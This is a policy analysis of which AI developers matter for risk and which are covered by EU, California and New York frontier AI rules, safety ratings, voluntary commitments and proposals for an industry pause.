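These estimates are speculative. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI started from Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Sora and Veo 2 produced better videos according to user preferences and leaderboards, and their developers had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI inferred that both had probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It found no image, audio or game-playing model above that threshold.

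Removing the three video models would barely change the map. OpenAI would go from eight models to seven and Google from six to four, but the number of developers would stay at 12. But Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule out that Kling, a video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had crossed the threshold. If it had, Kuaishou would have joined the list because of a video model alone.

Whether including it would be wrong depends on the purpose. A video generator has to learn something about how objects move, and some researchers hope that this will help machines understand the physical world. A forecaster might therefore track Kuaishou, but rank it well below a company with a strong language model. For someone worried about fraud or faked evidence, a video developer is important however little its model has learned about physics, and a cheaper model that imitates real people may be worse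 than a large one built not to.

### When general models take over narrow work

Any list of narrow actors will need frequent revision, because general models keep moving into specialised fields. In 2019, translation looked like a job for a separate program, but now a single language model can translate and do many other tasks. General models have not moved as far into biology, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that they may increasingly be able to imitate parts of a restricted biological tool by using published papers, public data and open-source software. People without expert training may also use agents to build new tools for narrow tasks.

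If general models become able to help people rebuild a specialised biological tool, keeping that tool private will offer less protection than it does now. A list of developers that matter in biology would then need to include companies that train only general models.

A firm once classed as narrow may lose its importance when a general model can do the same job, if its own model is its only advantage. Isomorphic Labs also has its own drug programmes and agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis, which a rival wouldn't gain from a better language model. Its technical lead may be less secure. Scientific American reports that other researchers have come close to matching AlphaFold 3. Gabriele Corso, who leads a non-profit company developing a competing system, doubts that private data explains the new engine's results. If Corso is right, competitors could catch up using publicly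 available data.

Some narrow systems may become more important as general models improve. A biological tool that requires expertise has few users, but an agent that can operate it lets many more people use it. The developer's decisions about access then matter more, even if the developer hasn't changed the tool.

Developers also adapt general models into narrow ones. The Frontier Model Forum mentions one built from Gemma, Google's general language model, that produced a new hypothesis about cancer cells. A mapmaker who files it under biology should record Gemma as its base model as well, because a change to Gemma could affect the biology model's abilities and safeguards.

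### Suppliers and users

Many companies in the AI industry neither train a leading general model nor own a dangerous narrow one. Epoch AI groups them by what they do:

| Type | Examples | What would happen if one stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip companies | NVIDIA, TSMC | Most large developers would struggle to expand |
| Cloud companies | Microsoft, Amazon | Developers that rent their chips would lose computing power |
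| Data vendors | Scale AI, Mercor | Developers could usually hire another vendor |
| Application firms | Perplexity | Developers would lose a customer |

The last column suggests including a supplier if the leading developers would need many months to replace it. NVIDIA and TSMC, which manufactures NVIDIA's chips, easily meet this standard. A typical data vendor doesn't, although one with rare expertise might.

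How quickly a customer can replace an AI system depends on where it is used as well as on the system itself. An ordinary company can often switch language models in an afternoon. The Pentagon found it much harder when it fell out with Anthropic in 2026 over limits on the use of Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and that connecting other models to classified networks took a lot of work. A supplier that seems replaceable in the industry as a whole can therefore be essential in military AI.

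Application firms need a different rule, because their importance depends on what their products let customers do. Perplexity answers questions using models, some of them from other companies. Palantir relies mostly on other firms' models, but its customers use its products to choose military targets. A rule that excluded every firm that builds on another's model would treat the two companies alike.

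### A second list, organised by harm

The simplest way to handle these cases is to keep the list of general developers and add a second list for actors that matter for a specific reason. Relaxing the main list's rule to include Isomorphic Labs would be worse, because the rule would then have to admit anyone with a good specialised system, and the list would soon run to hundreds of names.

The second list works best when it has a heading for each type of harm, with its own test:

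| Harm | Test for inclusion | Likely entries |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Controls a high-concern design tool, a base model for such tools, or a point where others can stop misuse | Tool developers, DNA manufacturers |
| Military | Builds or uses software that greatly speeds up the choice of targets | Defence software firms, armed forces |
| Cyber | Has a system that can find and exploit unknown flaws with little expert help | Security firms, intelligence agencies, general developers |
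| Deception | Offers realistic imitations of people or events on a large scale | Video and voice developers |
| Physical accidents | Runs many vehicles or machines on the same software | Driverless taxi companies |
| Loss of supply | Leading developers would need many months to replace it | Chip and cloud companies |

An organisation can appear under several headings and also on the main list. Each entry should name the system, state who controls access to it and give the date of the last check. The date matters most in biology, where Zakaria reports that most of the 57 advanced tools had appeared within 18 months of the research.

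This arrangement is hard to apply because somebody has to judge each field separately, and an expert on viruses may know nothing about targeting software. The tests also contain vague words such as "greatly" and "many". These words are precise enough for an analyst choosing which developers to watch, but a legislator would need to replace them with criteria that a company could check.

The eight organisations come out as follows:

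| Organisation | Place on the second list | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Biological, deception | AlphaFold and other biology models, and the Veo video models |
| DeepSeek | None | Already on the main list for its general models |
| Mistral | None | Same |
| Safe Superintelligence | None | No known specialised system |
| Isomorphic Labs | Biological | A powerful private design engine, useful for both drugs and outbreak response |
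| Waymo | Physical accidents | One software fault could affect a whole fleet |
| NVIDIA | Loss of supply | Most large developers depend on its chips |
| Palantir | Military | Maven's role in choosing and striking targets |

Waymo's place is the easiest to dispute. A fault in its software could injure people in several cities at once, so a transport regulator should list it. An analyst interested only in harms on the scale of a pandemic or a war could drop the heading for physical accidents, and Waymo with it. Anyone can modify DeepSeek's published models and connect them to biological tools. If tests showed that such a combination gave non-experts dangerous abilities, DeepSeek would also need a biological entry, even if it had never built a biological system.

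## Which developers AI laws cover

The European Union, California and New York all start with a model's training compute when they decide which developers to cover. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one the two states use, and the states also consider the company's revenue.

### The European Union's 10²⁵ threshold

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market. All of them must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to developers wherever they are headquartered, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

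A general-purpose model falls into the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission describes the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it.
2. It may argue that the model doesn't belong in the upper tier, for example because the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.
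3. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the developer hears of the decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

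Because developers can object, the rule's coverage depends partly on how capable the most advanced models are. The threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission changes it, but when a developer objects, the Commission compares its model with the most advanced ones. Mistral has models above the threshold but was more than a year behind the leader in September 2026, so it would have a reasonable case for exemption. DeepSeek's V3.2 model is below the threshold, but the company was only about six months behind, so the Commission could consider designating one of its models. That might not succeed, since a model six months behind doesn't literally match the most advanced ones.

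Companies that modify someone else's model rarely take on these duties. They do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, the same threshold that applies to general-purpose models in the lower tier. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10²⁴, or nearly four-fifths of what DeepSeek used to train V3.2 from scratch. A company that exceeds this threshold still has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The rule exempts thousands of firms that adapt models for ordinary business, but the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of extra training can weaken a model's safeguards.

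### Enforcement without a public list

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the later deadline covers most of the models on Epoch AI's 2025 list.

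The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients when she spoke to Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), puts their number at more than 30. Some of the requests were about copyright and transparency, so that figure can't be taken as a count of developers of models with systemic risk.

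The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). As of early December 2026, neither an official list nor a count of notifications appeared to be public. The Commission has also declined to say which versions of models are available in the EU (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Outsiders still have to rely on compute estimates, which put the number of developers at 12 in mid-2025 and at least 13 since. Some of these developers may not offer their large models in Europe.

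### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the California Department of Technology, this compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving work from pretraining to post-training.

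A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators two days before the final votes were due, sets out what each tier has to do:

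| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
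| Publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally | No | Yes |
| Face fines of up to $1 million for failing to publish, report or follow its framework | No | Yes |

The last row means that a smaller developer has to report an accident but does not face that fine if it fails to.

California's phrase "designed for generality" refers to what the developer was trying to build, whereas the EU asks whether a model displays significant generality. If a developer builds a model for one purpose and it turns out to be good at many, as happened with the Transformer, the model might count in Europe and not in California. A court would probably be sceptical of a company that argued its chatbot was not designed for generality.

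### Why the revenue line rose from $100 million

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue line at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million in September 2025, and the Assembly committee lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not record who asked for the higher line.

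The main business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, had publicly asked for the law to focus on how risky a model was, not on the size of its developer. They warned that small companies could build dangerous models too. Raising the revenue threshold moved the bill further from that request. The change makes more sense as relief for mid-sized companies. Anthropic used a similar argument in supporting SB 53, which it praised for sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens.

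The higher revenue threshold makes little difference to the best-known developers today. Even MiniMax, the smallest of the eight companies in Epoch AI's revenue estimates, was earning at a rate of $800 million a year by September 2026. But the law uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company that earned $200 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026 would have only the lighter duties until the end of 2026.

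### How many companies California reaches

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine American and international frameworks up to June 2026, gives the most explicit estimate of which developers would be covered. In Epoch AI's data, it finds three models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), and it concludes that the law would cover only their developers, xAI and OpenAI.

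The CSIS count is almost certainly too low. Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would govern developers "like Anthropic", and it presumably knew roughly how much compute it was using. OpenAI's place in the count depends on GPT-4.5, although another Epoch AI estimate for that model is only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. CSIS also applies the $500 million test to the whole law, but the test affects only the stricter tier.

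Chip holdings are a better indication. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each had enough chips to exceed the compute threshold many times over. All five probably also pass the revenue test, xAI because its revenue is now counted with SpaceX's. Five is therefore a more realistic estimate than two for the number of developers in the stricter tier, though a company with enough chips may not have used them for a single large run.

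Published safety frameworks don't show which developers California's law covers. A company can publish one without having trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company required to publish one may have failed to. Some frameworks also predate the law. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic wrote that it already published one and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. California has no public register of large frontier developers, so anyone listing the compliant companies has to search their websites one by one.

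### Reviewing the definitions

Every year, the California Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can make the changes, although an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition by regulation.

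The department has to consider similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of researchers, companies and the open-source community. It must also consider how simple the test is, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

These criteria conflict. A company can plan its training compute, but outsiders can rarely verify it. Outsiders could verify a capability test more easily, since anyone with access to a model can run benchmarks, but the company wouldn't know the result before training. Revenue meets both criteria for companies that publish accounts, but it provides no information about the model. The existing combination of compute and revenue is a fairly natural compromise. Its main weakness is that outsiders can rarely verify the compute figure.

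The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened on frontier AI recommended more flexibility. It pointed to the EU, where the Commission can consider benchmark results, the size of the data set and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. But with that flexibility, a company just below the compute threshold can't be sure which tier it is in.

### New York and other states

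New York's RAISE Act began with a different test. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It also covered some cheaper models produced by distillation. CSIS attributes this provision to concern about DeepSeek's R1 and notes that the act would not have covered a small, powerful model made in another way.

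Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that replaced this test with California's. Gluck explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that both laws now use thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research. It gives developers 72 hours to report most critical incidents, instead of California's 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

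New York's most useful addition for mapping AI developers is a register of large frontier developers. Each must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services that gives its business names and main owners, and renew it every two years. A private company's statement must include anyone who has held at least 5% of the company in the past five years. The department must publish a list of the companies that have filed, though this official list will omit any company that wrongly fails to file.

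Massachusetts is considering the same thresholds as California. Illinois has approved a law that requires outside evaluation of frontier models, a requirement that California and New York both dropped from their bills. Michigan is considering a rule that would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million for all models in the past year. CSIS reads this as an attempt to include DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost about $6 million but followed many expensive experiments.

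### No federal rule of this kind

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by June 2026, when the CSIS comparison ends. The Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. It also wanted a light national law that would override state laws, and published recommendations for one in March 2026.

Concern about safety grew after Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Mythos model in April 2026, because the model could find thousands of software flaws by itself. The White House considered requiring a government review before release, but the order it issued in June was voluntary, as was the accord that six companies signed in September. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let a federal centre test models before release, but companies can decline.

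The government imposed one binding rule in June, barring anyone who wasn't an American citizen from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Because the rule named the models, nobody had to estimate compute or revenue, but a lasting statute couldn't rely on naming models.

If Congress passes a law, states could adopt its definition. California's technology department must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

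### Regulating companies instead of models

Some critics of the compute threshold would prefer to decide coverage by looking at the company first. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a law should cover developers based on what the whole organisation does. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

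One of their arguments is that training compute is becoming a worse measure of capability. In September 2024, just before Newsom vetoed SB 53's stricter predecessor, SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although OpenAI had almost certainly trained it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule based on training compute doesn't count the computing power a model uses while answering.

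Compute is also getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model's total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a training run after a failure. If a model keeps learning after release, its total might keep growing for as long as anyone uses it. Legislators could answer each question, but states might answer differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever accounting method kept them below the threshold.

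Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is that some dangers don't come from any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's monitoring systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method that the company guarded badly. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below the threshold. A law that applies to the company can require it to manage all of these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the business. A medicine, by contrast, doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product.

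Companies may try to avoid a spending rule by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled firms as one, and that such a split would be easy to notice in an industry with so few large developers. California groups firms in a simple way by including affiliates' revenue.

A company rule can miss a small but capable developer, and this objection is harder to answer. Newsom's expert group warned against general measures of company size for this reason, giving DeepSeek as its example. It also warned that such measures could bring in huge firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. Measuring spending on AI research avoids most of that second problem, because an oil company's AI budget is a far better guide to its AI work than its revenue is.

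DeepSeek is an awkward example for defenders of a compute rule, however. V3.2 used about a twenty-fourth of the compute threshold in California's law, so the law wouldn't have covered DeepSeek's known models even without a revenue requirement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, because the newest risks are likely to appear at those companies. This is a persuasive reason to regulate the leaders, but it leaves small developers uncovered. They also suggest a mixed rule, in which training one large model makes the whole company subject to the law. SB 53 already comes close, since it requires a large developer's framework to cover its internal use of models and its security as well as the models it releases.

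### Two companies under each rule

Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a general language model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a firm with $20 billion in revenue uses the same compute to train a model that can only forecast the weather. Both offer their models in the EU, California and New York.

In the EU, the start-up's model is 20 times above the threshold for systemic risk. The company has to notify the Commission and take on all the upper-tier duties unless it can show that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. Any fine could reach €15 million, because that limit applies when it is higher than 3% of turnover, which for this company is only $1.5 million. The systemic-risk threshold doesn't apply to the weather model, which isn't general-purpose.

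Under California's law, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. New York treats it much the same way and doesn't require it to register. If a large company bought the start-up, the new owner's revenue would count and the stricter duties would apply. Neither law covers the weather firm, despite its $20 billion in revenue, because revenue matters only for a company that has trained a frontier model.

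Whether Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover the start-up depends on its budget. Its training run would take about 59,000 H100s for 100 days, or roughly 140 million chip-hours, and would cost about $280 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The rule would not cover the start-up unless it spent another $720 million on staff, data and other experiments in the same year. Michigan's proposed spending test would easily cover it.

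| Rule | Start-up with a general model | Large firm with a weather model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties | No duties as a general-purpose model |
| California's SB 53 | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| More than $1 billion spent on general AI | Probably not covered | Covered only if it also has a large general AI programme |
| Compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, with no other test | Covered | Covered |
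| Revenue above $500 million, with no other test | Not covered | Covered |

The last two rows are hypothetical, but they show why legislators added other tests. A test based only on compute would cover a harmless weather model, and one based only on revenue would cover the weather firm but miss the start-up. All three laws exclude the weather firm by requiring that a model be general.

The drawback of that requirement is that the first three answers in the large firm's column would stay the same even if its model predicted how a virus could escape the immune system instead of predicting tomorrow's rain. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. SB 53 doesn't resolve that objection, because it excludes specialised models of any size. Laws other than these frontier AI laws may still apply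 to dangerous biology.

### The eight organisations under the laws

These results rest on public compute estimates and assume that each developer offers its models in the places concerned. They are not official rulings.

| Organisation | EU upper tier | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Probably, with the stricter duties because of Alphabet's revenue |
| DeepSeek | Not for models up to V3.2, unless the Commission designates one | No known model above 10²⁶ FLOP |
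| Mistral | Yes, but with a case for exemption | No known model above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Safe Superintelligence | No, because it has nothing on the market | Possibly, with lighter duties |
| Isomorphic Labs | No, because its system is narrow | No, for the same reason |
| Waymo | No, because its system is narrow | No, for the same reason |
| NVIDIA | Yes, for its own language model | No known model above 10²⁶ FLOP |
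| Palantir | No, unless it heavily modifies another firm's model | No known model of its own above 10²⁶ FLOP |

Under California's law, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a large enough training run, so Safe Superintelligence could already have to report critical incidents without having released anything. The public would have no way of knowing, because the duty to publish begins only when a company makes a model available to others, and New York's register covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

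NVIDIA falls in the EU's upper tier only because of its own language model. SB 1047 would have placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters as well as on developers, but California left out the duties on operators when it wrote SB 53. None of the three laws imposes duties on NVIDIA for selling chips.

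## Whom safety ratings, agreements and forecasts include

Legislators have to write a general rule, but people who aren't writing laws can pick specific developers. Campaigners choose which companies to grade, companies choose which promises to sign, and plaintiffs choose whom to sue. Each choice implies a view about who could speed up or stop AI development.

### Ratings of developers

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Aguirre heads, publishes the best-known rating, the *AI Safety Index*. For the fourth edition (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

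The list of companies that the Future of Life Institute grades has grown slowly. In 2024 the institute graded Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By December 2025 it was grading eight companies (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Mistral is the one new company in the July 2026 edition.

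Most companies qualify because they have deployed one of the most capable models, or did so in the past and are still investing in new ones. The institute judged this partly from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. It also wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why it added Mistral.

The institute made an exception to keep DeepSeek on the list for one more edition, although it had no model in Arena's top ten when the institute checked on 11 April 2026. The institute cited DeepSeek's "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research", which is closer to a test of aims than of capability. It was a good decision, since DeepSeek's next model put it about six months behind the leader by September.

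Eight of the nine rated companies were among the ten developers within about a year of the leader in September. The rating leaves out the other two developers, Thinking Machines Lab and, more seriously, Moonshot, which had the third-best score on Epoch AI's index.

The regional rule also limits what the rating can show about Europe. One company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, so the institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem. The European part of that conclusion rests on Mistral, the only European company the institute graded.

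METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, instead includes developers that have published a policy on severe risks from their models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 that had done so. Only five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) are also in the AI Safety Index. The other seven are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA.

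METR's rule suits its purpose of comparing what the policies contain. METR found that eight of the 12 developers had set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. But the list would be misleading as a map of risky developers, because a company can stay off it by publishing nothing.

### The Seoul commitments

Most of those policies follow from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework for assessing severe risks. According to the British government's press release, they also agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce.

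The only real test for inclusion was willingness to sign. Samsung and IBM are therefore on the list, although neither is near the frontier, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not. DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have, however, made similar promises under a separate set of Chinese commitments.

NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, which brought the total to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records no later additions. By METR's count, this is what the 20 had published:

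| Published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A policy on severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

All three Chinese signatories are in the last row, which comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai in mid-2026.

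Publishing a policy is a lenient test of whether a company kept the promise. Cohere's policy mainly covers problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs, with little about catastrophes. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked every part of the commitments and found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short.

Conditions for halting development help show which companies would actually stop. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta both set such conditions and were within a year of the leader in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that all four had since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had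 put anything durable in its place.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, does have a capability test for membership. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The forum made this definition looser than "state of the art" so that more companies could join.

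This is close to the twelve-month comparison on Epoch AI's index, which ten developers passed in September 2026. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists only six members as of mid-2025, and two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, are not among the ten.

The other criteria explain part of the difference. A company can qualify by deploying frontier models at scale without training them, which Amazon and Microsoft do through their cloud businesses. Members also have to:

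- acknowledge publicly that frontier models carry risks, and publish guidelines for evaluating them
- show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release
- support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders
- help to fund the forum for at least three years.

DeepSeek's lack of published guidelines would be enough for it to fail. xAI has published some, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

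The forum's members have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. This is much easier among companies that already take the risks seriously, but a warning shared only among them may never reach the developers least prepared for it.

Here are the ten leading developers of September 2026, in order of their scores, on each of these lists:

| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Signed in Seoul | On METR's list of policies | Forum member, mid-2025 |
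|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot | Not graded | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes | Yes, as Google |
| Alibaba | D- | No | No | No |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No | No |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | Yes | No | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not graded | No | No | No |

### Who has to be in a pause

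In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers called for a coordinated slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company should make its own technology safe, and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA thought market forces were enough. Microsoft's Satya Nadella liked the idea of "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a few companies to control it.

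American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Future of Life Institute found that every company set similar conditions for supporting a pause. Several well-resourced developers, in countries including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Nobody has defined "well-resourced", so a company that wants to keep going can cite almost any developer outside the agreement as its reason.

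How much does one missing developer matter? If the participants freeze their models and everyone else continues, the pause holds back the frontier only until the nearest outsider catches up. Scores on Epoch AI's index have been rising by about 14 points a year, so an outsider that keeps to that pace needs

months to catch up = 12 × points behind ÷ 14.

The September scores give these results:

| Who pauses | Nearest outsider | Months until it catches up |
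|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI | Moonshot | 4.5 |
| All 20 Seoul signatories | Moonshot | 4.5 |
| All nine companies in the AI Safety Index | Moonshot | 4.5 |
| Those nine and Moonshot | Thinking Machines Lab | 10.5 |
| All ten leading developers | MiniMax | 12.6 |

Expanding the group from four companies to 20 gains no time because it still excludes Moonshot. Adding Moonshot to the nine companies in the AI Safety Index more than doubles the time.

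These figures are rough. Outsiders might slow down once they had no better models to learn from, and Liang's estimate that DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind suggests that the index overrates at least some Chinese developers. But ByteDance has no score and could be closer than any developer in the table.

Inviting every company to join an agreement creates more chances for a refusal and more sites to inspect. If each company independently had a 90% chance of accepting a given text, four companies would all accept it 66% of the time, and 20 companies only 12% of the time. The real figures would differ because companies influence one another. A weak developer may also object more strongly than a leader, since a freeze would keep it behind its competitors.

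The best list of signatories for a pause among companies includes every company close enough to catch up during the planned pause, and no others. A six-month pause would need fewer signatories than a two-year one.

### Two lawsuits about slowing down

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that rivals give subscribers less for their money when they agree to develop AI more slowly than competition would require. The plaintiffs say the companies reached this agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed it.

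The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between companies, but accept that a company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman thought companies could begin without one. A court would still have to decide whether an essay and some approving posts amount to an agreement.

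The list of defendants is based on what chief executives and founders said that day, so it leaves out Meta. But Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to a statement from July. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed that statement, which asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was one of them. Anyone recording Meta's position therefore has to decide whether Zhao or Zuckerberg speaks for the company, and on what Meta will do, it is surely Zuckerberg.

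The second lawsuit does name Meta, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders about the dangers to humanity.

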